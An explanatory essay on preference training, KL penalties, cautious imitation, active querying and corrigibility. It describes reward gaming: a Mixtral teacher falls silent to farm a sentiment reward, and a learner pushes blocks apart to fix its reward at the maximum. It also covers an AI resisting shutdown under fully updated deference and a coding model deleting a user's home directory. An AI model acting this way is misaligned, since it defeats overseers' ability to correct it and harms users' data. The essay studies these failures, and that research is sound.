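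More human data might seem to solve this by shrinking the leftover probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, $\xi$, which has a human history to learn from and then faces something new. It is a Bayesian mixture of all the predictors that a computer program could implement, and it gives shorter programs more starting weight. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ that scores above $v$ and satisfies, in bits,

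$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

- $K(\cdot)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.
- $U$ is the function that the policy maximizes, such as total reward.
- $E$ is an event that has just happened for the first time.
- $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history $h$ so far.
- $d$ is a small constant, the length of some general-purpose code.

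(The printed theorem divides the right-hand side by log 2, but the proof supports the form given here.) The divergence covers every action from the event to the end of the policy's life. The proof works by constructing a twin for each predictor:

1. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until $E$ happens. After that, it predicts the actions of a policy that scores above $v$.
2. The twin's program needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side of the bound. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
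3. Until $E$ happens, the two predictors agree about everything, so no amount of human data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, the twins together hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the total weight. The imitator gives every later sequence of actions at least that fraction of the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most $\Delta$ bits.

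If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the imitator would have about a billionth of its weight on the high-scoring policy. Switching to that policy would add at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, of KL divergence from the imitator, however long the policy then continued. The agent could also imitate people for years without adding any divergence, then use the whole KL limit at the first suitable event.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem for the pessimistic agent uses almost the same construction, but there the agent's uncertainty makes it avoid the unprecedented event. Here the imitator can't rule out that people would suddenly start maximizing $U$, and that uncertainty can let an optimizer maximize $U$ while staying close to the imitator.

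The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because the simplest events will already have happened, so a new event takes longer to describe. But this effect is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such event is the arrival of time step $T$, which takes about as many bits to describe as the number $T$. There are always larger numbers with short descriptions, such as $10^{100}$, which is far beyond the size of any dataset. They mention self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since these keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

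The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, and a weak optimizer might not find it. It also doesn't show that high-scoring policies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue this separately for an agent that could obtain near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of its own reward. A penalty must at least keep such an agent away from near-maximal reward.

### A teacher who stops talking

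Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this problem in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model trained to predict text but not trained on preferences. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored its sentiment from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

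Mixtral also served as the reference policy. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from it at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They had tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges use few tokens, so more of them fit into a conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. A budget of 10 nats wasn't enough for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost all of it moving toward silence.

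Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. This matches the theorem, in which a policy incurs the divergence once, when it switches to a simple pattern. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length without raising the limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token fell, but empty replies became no rarer with a limit of 10 nats and more common with 20. For this reason, they recommend that developers track total divergence.

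GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared transcripts from the different teachers:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

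A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference policy does in only one of every $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the AI teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral learned to imitate. They based this on plausibility and didn't measure how often such silences occur in Mixtral's training text.

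They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say it doesn't directly confirm the theorem. Both Mixtral and the training process were too weak for that. Silence was a simple pattern and probably the best one for reward, but its simplicity didn't come from being the best, so the experiment doesn't test that step of the argument. They also acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. They say a problem with the ideal imitator should make developers wary as real imitators become more careful.

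### A reference policy that leaves some probability out

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the reference policy with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model it takes seriously would give. Call this imitator $\nu_\alpha$ and the true demonstrator $\mu$. As long as the true demonstrator is among those models, $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, and therefore

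$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\nu_\alpha(a)}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\Big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never invent a reference, the imitator gives that response zero probability, and no reward can raise it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

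A drawback is that the imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one. If it gives two actions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, a policy that always takes one or the other diverges from it by at least $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 nats, in a single step, because the policy's probabilities for those actions add up to 1 and the imitator's add up to only 0.7. If the models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and any policy that acts has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the policy to decline to act. Ideally, it would then ask a human demonstrator to choose. This version of the penalty does produce queries, and the policy makes them before it acts.

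Queries could be frequent for a language model. If the models' minimum probabilities added up to 0.99 at every token, the imitator would make at least one query in more than 99% of 500-token answers.

Imitation may also limit what the policy can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards can be extrapolated to a new situation, past behavior probably can be too. The first reader expected rewards to generalize further, since a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to reproduce the steps. Cohen and colleagues largely concede the objection, claiming to offer a path to somewhat superhuman systems that aren't catastrophic, but not to the best possible performance.

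Nobody can run the cautious imitator as defined, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. An ensemble of models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe the closest practical relative. Their algorithm takes $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones:

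1. It picks one of the models at random and samples a response from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to the response.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these figures divided by the average of all of them.
4. If it rejects the response, it tries again, and after $R$ failed rounds it abstains.

For any set of unsafe responses, the probability that the algorithm produces one is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the algorithm gives each response the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the cautious imitator's rule, applied to whole responses and to a fixed group of models. But Kalai and colleagues use the algorithm to filter outputs, whereas Cohen and colleagues want a reference policy for training.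 The algorithm also doesn't send the question to a person when it abstains.

In a test with 30 image prompts, two sources were ordinary and the third hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would produce a compromised image a third of the time, but consensus sampling with $s = 2$ never produced one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The third source was deliberately easy to exclude, since it generated only images that the ordinary sources would almost never generate. Text is likely to be harder because, as Kalai and colleagues warn, even harmless language models may overlap very little on long responses, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain. They expect it to work better for short or tightly specified answers. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks failed samples to identify unsafe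 models and exclude them from the group.

### When the reward is wrong

A better imitator would still leave errors in the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty grows too slowly to protect against them. They measure how well the preference data covers a policy with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

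The more a policy favors responses that are rare under the reference policy, the higher this coefficient is, and the more comparisons it takes to tell how good the policy is. In the example with the invented reference, the coefficient is about 4,700, but the KL divergence is only 5.7. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when the ratio, and with it the need for data, is large.

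Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which is $C^\pi - 1$, up to a constant factor that depends on the definition. If this penalty replaces the KL penalty in the example at the same weight of 1, the answer's probability rises from 0.01% to only 0.06%. Raising it to 69% would take a lead of nearly 14,000 points instead of 10. A developer would probably choose a different weight, but the two penalties would still grow at very different rates.

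Huang and colleagues' algorithm combines both penalties and changes only one line of direct preference optimization. They prove that it can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. Ordinary methods generally need data that covers every policy they might produce. Huang and colleagues regard their penalty as a form of pessimism because it discounts responses about which the comparisons provide little information. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and they show that the same guarantee is impossible without some such reward model. It also assumes that the labeled responses came from the reference policy, which allows distance from that policy to stand in for uncertainty. Selecting unusual comparisons for labeling would weaken this connection.

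*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors that are rare but enormous. It treats the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its responses are no better than the reference policy's.

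For example, suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses under the reference policy. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points in average reward and has a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is still at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the first policy would have a divergence of about 9.9 nats, and producing larger errors wouldn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

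Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors in two open reward models are heavy-tailed. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would exploit one of the models. Using the best one 1% of the time would move the policy 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They prove that weakening the penalty can make true value arbitrarily high if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and they think future reward sources could have heavier tails. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the particular failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause.

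Later work puts the caution in the reward model instead of the KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without the KL penalty than with it, despite moving far from the reference policy. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led the policy to exploit the model's errors. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't indicate whether a policy is good, as the silent teacher already showed for small divergences.

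*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) keeps the penalty but takes the lowest reward from an ensemble. Each ensemble member is a policy, and its reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference policy, with a correction for each prompt. The reference policy cancels when the lowest reward is put into the formula for the optimum, so the result, apart from the correction, is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives to the response. This again resembles the cautious imitator, except that the formula rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which removes the leftover probability that the imitator would have used to ask.

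### Training without the penalty

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers don't always include an explicit KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but that policies typically stay close to where they started anyway because developers rarely train them until they stop changing. They kept the penalty for every method in their own path-finding experiments.

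The main argument for the penalty also depends on the task. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, training doesn't rely on a reward model that is accurate only near familiar responses, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference. Preserving variety is still a reason to use the penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a simplified problem with a fixed set of possible answers. In that problem, without the penalty and with small enough training steps, policies trained with REINFORCE or with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, eventually put all their probability on a single answer. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a policy trained using GRPO with a KL penalty kept using both groups.

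Without the penalty on distance from the reference policy, how close the policy stays to human imitation depends on when training stops. A developer who trains for longer, or with larger steps, may move the policy much further from the reference policy.

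## Whether these procedures amount to mentor deference

Four procedures in preference training might count as mentor deference: active label selection, routing, the KL penalty toward an ordinary imitator, and the KL penalty toward a conservative imitator that asks for help. Researchers have run the first three, but the fourth is only a proposal. Most researchers working on these procedures want to save labels or stop a model from exploiting its reward, and don't discuss mentors. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation of how the procedures work, except where a view is attributed to someone by name.

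### An unexplained folder

A user asks a coding assistant to clean up a project directory. The assistant finds a folder called old_runs among the temporary files. The user never mentioned this folder, which probably holds leftover test output but could be the only copy of three months of measurements. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide operations that destroy data.

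Suppose the pessimistic agent takes both possibilities seriously, and deleting the measurements would earn no reward. Deletion would then earn zero in the worst case, so the agent either leaves the folder alone or lets its mentor, here the user, decide. If the disk is full and leaving the folder might also earn nothing, the agent always lets the user decide. The user's decision then determines what happens to the folder.

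Under active label selection, the language model writes two transcripts of a similar cleanup during training. In one it deletes everything, and in the other it lists the unfamiliar folder and asks about it. The reward models differ on which transcript a labeler would prefer, so the pipeline sends the pair to a person, who picks the second. The next round of training makes deletion a little less likely. But the labeler wasn't deciding what to do with a real folder, and the deletion in the first transcript had already happened, presumably in a sandbox, before the labeler saw it. When the finished assistant later finds old_runs, this procedure doesn't send a query to anyone.

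Routing works the same way for pairs the machine is unsure about. If the machine confidently prefers the thorough cleanup, it labels the pair itself, and training pushes the assistant toward deleting.

The KL penalty toward an ordinary imitator involves no query. Suppose the reference policy deletes such a folder without asking 1 time in 100, and the reward model scores this more thorough cleanup 0.1 points higher than the alternatives. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the best policy deletes the folder without asking 60% of the time.

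A conservative imitator gives deletion zero probability if even one of its plausible models predicts that the person would never delete an unexplained folder. No policy within a finite KL divergence of the imitator can then delete the folder. The policy can decline to act, which leaves the files in place until a person decides what to do with them.

| Procedure | Who is uncertain? | About what? | Does the query come before the action? | What does the answer do? | Does the rule last for life? |
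|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent, for comparison | The agent that must act | Consequences of actions | Yes | Becomes the action, and adds data | Yes |
| Active label selection | Usually the reward model | Which response a labeler would choose | No | Changes later weights | No, it ends with labeling |
| Routing | The machine labeler | Which response a labeler would choose | No, but it comes before the label | Takes the place of the machine's label | No, it ends with labeling |
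| KL penalty, ordinary imitator | The imitator, but its uncertainty triggers nothing | What a person would do | No query | No answer | No, the penalty ends with training |
| KL penalty, conservative imitator | The imitator | What a person would do | Yes, when the policy declines to act | Becomes the action, and adds data | Yes in theory |

### Entries open to dispute

The entry for who is uncertain under active selection has exceptions. Some methods, such as Ji and colleagues', have no separate reward model, so the network whose uncertainty is used to select queries is the same one that will later talk to users. This brings them closer to mentor deference, but the uncertainty is still about which of two finished responses people prefer, and the pipeline has to detect it.

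Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, would make the assistant itself uncertain about the goal. They favor assistance games, which treat the assistant and the user as two players with a shared goal that the assistant can't observe. In their view, this fixes important drawbacks of RLHF, including incentives to deceive. They also say researchers have explored such games only in simple settings.

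Routing is closer to mentor deference than the "no" in its row suggests. If we take labeling as the action, routing has nearly everything the five questions cover. The machine has to assign a label, is unsure, and passes the choice to a person, whose answer becomes the label. The rule applies for as long as the machine labels anything. Active selection alone lacks this structure because no machine was going to label the pairs. Routing is therefore deference, but only about labels. Each label is one training example among thousands, and the person who gives it has no say over what the assistant does to a particular folder.

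The KL penalty arguably already respects an ordinary imitator's uncertainty, because the imitator's probabilities express it, but a single probability does not distinguish between two situations. A 1% chance of deletion might mean that the person deletes such folders one time in a hundred. It might also mean that the imitator gives 99% to "this person never deletes them" and 1% to "this person always does." The penalty for deleting is the same either way. The conservative imitator would never query the person in the first situation and, if it counts both models as plausible, would always do so in the second.

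Even so, the policy trained against a conservative imitator doesn't have to ask whenever the imitator would. Suppose the imitator's lowest probability for deleting is 0.01. A policy that always deletes then departs from it by $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats, like one of those in the Mixtral experiment, allows this, so a policy could delete the folder without consulting anyone if the reward were large enough. Cohen and colleagues let the developer choose how much a sequence is worth if the policy stops partway, and note that a value of zero would encourage it to act whenever the limit allows. They list the need to ask for help as a limitation of their proposal, though it is the main attraction for human oversight. A developer who wanted more queries would have to tighten the limit or assign a higher value to stopping partway.

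"Yes in theory" is also generous, because the theory applies the limit to everything the policy does over its lifetime and assumes the imitator is always available. Language model developers normally use the reference policy only during training. If they trained against a conservative imitator and then released the policy without it, any later request for help would have to come from what the policy had learned. There is no evidence on whether such a policy would ask for help.

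A model can be required to ask before acting even when it is sure. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can require it to get permission before certain actions, though some prefer to let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. Such a requirement could matter for a fault Willison (2026) records, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, this happened most often when the model had full access without sandboxing, tried to redirect the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory in what he calls an honest mistake. If the model had no doubt about what it was deleting, a rule that it ask when in doubt wouldn't have helped.

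### The pipeline as the agent

The strongest argument that these procedures resemble mentor deference treats the whole training pipeline as the agent, including the reward model, the policy and the code that connects them. The agent's action is an update to the policy's weights. When the reward model doesn't clearly favor one response, the direction of the update is uncertain, so the pipeline queries a person before updating. On this reading, active label selection does query before acting, and the uncertain component is part of the agent. The rule can also apply for as long as the agent exists, since the pipeline exists only during the training run.

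This is an interpretation, not a claim by the people who designed these pipelines, but it has some merit. A bad update can affect every later conversation, so people have good reason to oversee each update. With direct preference optimization, the label fixes the direction of training on its pair, so a labeler who prefers the transcript that asks about old_runs pushes the policy toward asking.

But the labeler doesn't choose the update. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor picks an action from the same set as the agent. A labeler in the same role would compare possible updates to the assistant and could reject all of them. Instead, the labeler compares two texts and supplies at most one bit of information toward an update that may change billions of weights. The learning rate, the KL penalty and the way the network generalizes determine most of the result. A labeler who prefers the transcript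 in which the assistant asks about an unfamiliar folder can't tell whether it will now ask about unfamiliar folders or about every file.

A developer who tests a new version and decides whether to release it comes closer to choosing the update. That decision usually happens on a schedule, though, and the reward model's uncertainty doesn't trigger it.

The pipeline also continues training whether or not human labels have resolved its uncertainty. With a fixed labeling budget, greater uncertainty doesn't lead to more human labels. By contrast, a mentor-deferring agent that hands over a decision waits for the mentor to make it before acting on it.

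Mentor-deferring agents act alone when they see little reason to ask, so the analogy can hold even though comparisons with low uncertainty scores skip human review. But when the pessimistic agent acts alone, it chooses the policy with the best worst case, whereas a pipeline normally trains on the reward model's best guess or the machine's own label. If that guess is confidently wrong, nothing makes the update more cautious. Training on the lowest reward estimate in an ensemble would be closer to the agent's behavior. So would discarding confident pairs instead of labeling them by machine, as one version of Ji and colleagues' method does, because every comparison that changes the weights would then have a human label.

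Under the pipeline reading, active selection defers to people on the evidence for an update, but not on the update itself. Routing defers slightly more, because a person's answer replaces one the machine would have given, but neither procedure gives a person the choice that the mentor has.

### Asking about behavior before it happens

A robotics method comes nearer than any of these pipelines on timing. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask people about things an agent might do before it does them. They call the method ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization." It has four steps:

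1. Learn a simulator. A model learns from recorded behavior how the environment starts out and how it responds to actions.
2. Invent a trajectory. The method searches for a hypothetical sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximizes $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$. The acquisition function $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the simulator's probability for the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence has to be.
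3. Ask. The user labels each step of the trajectory good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
4. Deploy. The agent plans its actions using the simulator and the learned rewards.

Four versions of $J$ generate the questions. One produces trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees, using a measure mathematically equivalent to expected information gain. Another produces trajectories with the highest predicted reward, to expose behavior that the model wrongly scores as good. A third produces trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behavior, and the last produces trajectories unlike any the user has labeled.

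The high-reward questions can catch errors that routing by uncertainty misses because the reward model is confident in them. In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The early reward model had been trained on neutral states at the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, and it extrapolated that states still further in that direction were also good. The high-reward questions covered states in that far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent had acted on it.

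Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' queries covered only trajectories the agent had carried out in the training environment, where it rarely came near the trap. They recognized no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better at classifying handwritten digits that weren't in its training data and at a car racing game.

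ReQueST's advantage depended partly on the test environment differing from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Dropping the uncertainty questions hurt performance on digits and navigation, but in car racing, dropping the low-reward questions hurt most. All the users in these experiments were simulated and had access to the true reward.

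ReQueST meets one requirement that active label selection doesn't, because the person answers before the agent acts in the real environment. The uncertain reward model is also part of the agent that later plans and acts. On the other questions, ReQueST looks more like ordinary preference training. The person's answer becomes training data instead of directly deciding an action, and the questions stop at deployment. With a good enough simulator of file systems, ReQueST could ask whether deleting an unexplained folder is acceptable before any real folder was at risk, but after deployment it couldn't ask what this user keeps in old_runs.

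The user does get a kind of control that the other training procedures don't offer. The questions show what the reward model has learned, so the user can decide when it is ready. Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the uncertainty questions become hard for the user as well as the model.

### ReQueST with real people

Random exploration for the simulator could itself be dangerous, and real people might not give usable answers. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) addressed both concerns. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering through a simple 3D world while trying to avoid danger, and the simulator was trained on their recordings. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by the simulator and drawing a curve for each to show how good the situation was at every moment.

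The task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge of the arena. On average, the ReQueST agent ate two and an agent moving at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learner ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all mistakes contractors made while recording.

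A second task tested reward tampering. The distance between two blocks determined the reward the environment sent the agent, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at the maximum, and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent took its rewards from the model of human judgments and was the only agent that could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks in small arenas.

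Yet the questions in this study didn't depend on uncertainty, because Rahtz and colleagues left out those based on ensemble disagreement. They began with 500 clips of random behavior and added 200 with very high or very low predicted reward. The safety gains therefore show the value of asking before acting, but they aren't evidence for asking when unsure.

Other researchers have since used ReQueST as a baseline. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) adapts it to query single states, with only the labels "good" and "neutral". This change suits a comparison of how well methods learn goals, but it removes the label that marked danger.

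More recent robotics work tries to make the questions easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first watches a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying coffee past a laptop and a bystander. It works out which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered poorly, such as the distance to the bystander, and picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those aspects. It then tells the person what to focus on when choosing between them. In simulation, the targeted questions improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, both the targeting and the explanations helped.

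Merker and colleagues' robot is closer to the mentor-deferring agent because its own uncertainty prompts the question, and it tells the person what it is unsure about. But the person still compares trajectories rather than choosing the robot's next move. The robot's explanation also narrows the answer, because the robot interprets the answer as a judgment about only the aspects it named, so someone who rejects a trajectory because the cup passes over a sleeping cat has no way to convey that reason.

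All of these methods rely on people to recognize bad behavior. Rahtz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might tamper in ways people can't detect. Reddy and colleagues have a similar worry about long-running tasks such as managing public transit. A mentor who chooses the action needs this ability less. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but would never stumble into that sequence alone. For example, a user who would never delete old_runs by hand might still approve a forty-step cleanup script that deletes it at step 31.

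## Deferring when unsure and accepting correction when sure

A mentor-deferring agent turns to its mentor when it is unsure. But people may also need to correct an agent that hasn't asked them anything and is sure it is right. Corrigibility covers that case too, since it requires an agent to accept modification and shutdown whether or not it agrees. So even a training procedure that copied the mentor-deferring agent perfectly might fall short of corrigibility. How much uncertainty can contribute depends on why an uncertain agent would let a person stop it.

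### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a small assistance game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options:

1. Act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch.
2. Announce the action and wait. The human then allows the action or switches the robot off.
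3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the coding assistant finds the unexplained folder old_runs, and deleting it is worth +10 to the user if it holds leftovers and –10 if it holds the only copy of the measurements. If the assistant gives leftovers a probability of 0.6, deleting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If it waits and the user always decides correctly, only the good deletions go ahead, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average.

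Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options when the human is rational, meaning they allow exactly the actions that help them. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human. This is because the human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it well.

The advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and a small chance of human error can reverse it:

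| Probability that deletion is good | Delete at once | Wait for a perfect user | Wait for a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a confident assistant does better by waiting only if it is more likely to be wrong than the user is. If its confidence is 0.99, it has a 1% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for the user, so it goes ahead.

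Suppose the assistant waits anyway, the user says no, and the assistant could still delete the folder. If it initially thought there was a 60% chance that deletion was good, the refusal lowers that to about 7%, and stopping is the better choice. If it started at 99%, the probability falls only to 84%, and deletion still looks worth about 6.8. An agent that defers for this reason treats a refusal as evidence about what the user wants, and a strong enough prior belief outweighs that evidence.

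Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their general model, humans are less likely to err when more is at stake, according to the same logistic function that reward models use to predict labelers' choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to allow shutdown.

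Designers could strengthen the robot's reason to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this would make it less useful. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from added uncertainty is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's utility only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call a general form of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason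 to defer to them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a deliberately absurd example. An AI has three equally likely theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off, so the AI rules out blue. If it now guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. If it allows the shutdown, humans will pursue what they really want, which the AI should also prefer as long as they achieve more than half of that value.

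But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which of the two theories is right and act on it. It would expect this to achieve nearly all the possible value, which is more than it expects from humans. All three theories are wrong, but the AI can't learn that from observation because it never considered any others. If it expects to be able to learn later, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning.

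The same reasoning can be harmless in an ordinary case. The assistant could open the files in old_runs instead of asking, and most users would probably prefer that. The reasoning is dangerous when an agent's idea of what is good is wrong in a way that the agent can't discover.

In the same post, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replies that the AI in the example could be certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. With a broader starting distribution, he says, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to let people veto it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell also argues that if the AI's learned values are only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than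 they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop deferring while still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He also believes that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. He agrees that learning values is progress toward an AI that never needs correction, but says it doesn't help people shut down one that does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that people can't correct.

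Preference training lacks the broad starting distribution that Russell's reply depends on. The post reports MIRI's view that nobody knows how to build explicit uncertainty about human goals into a system trained like today's neural networks. Russell responds that this is true only of deep learning systems, but preference-trained language models are deep learning systems. An ensemble of reward models represents some uncertainty, but not about errors that all its members share.

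### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

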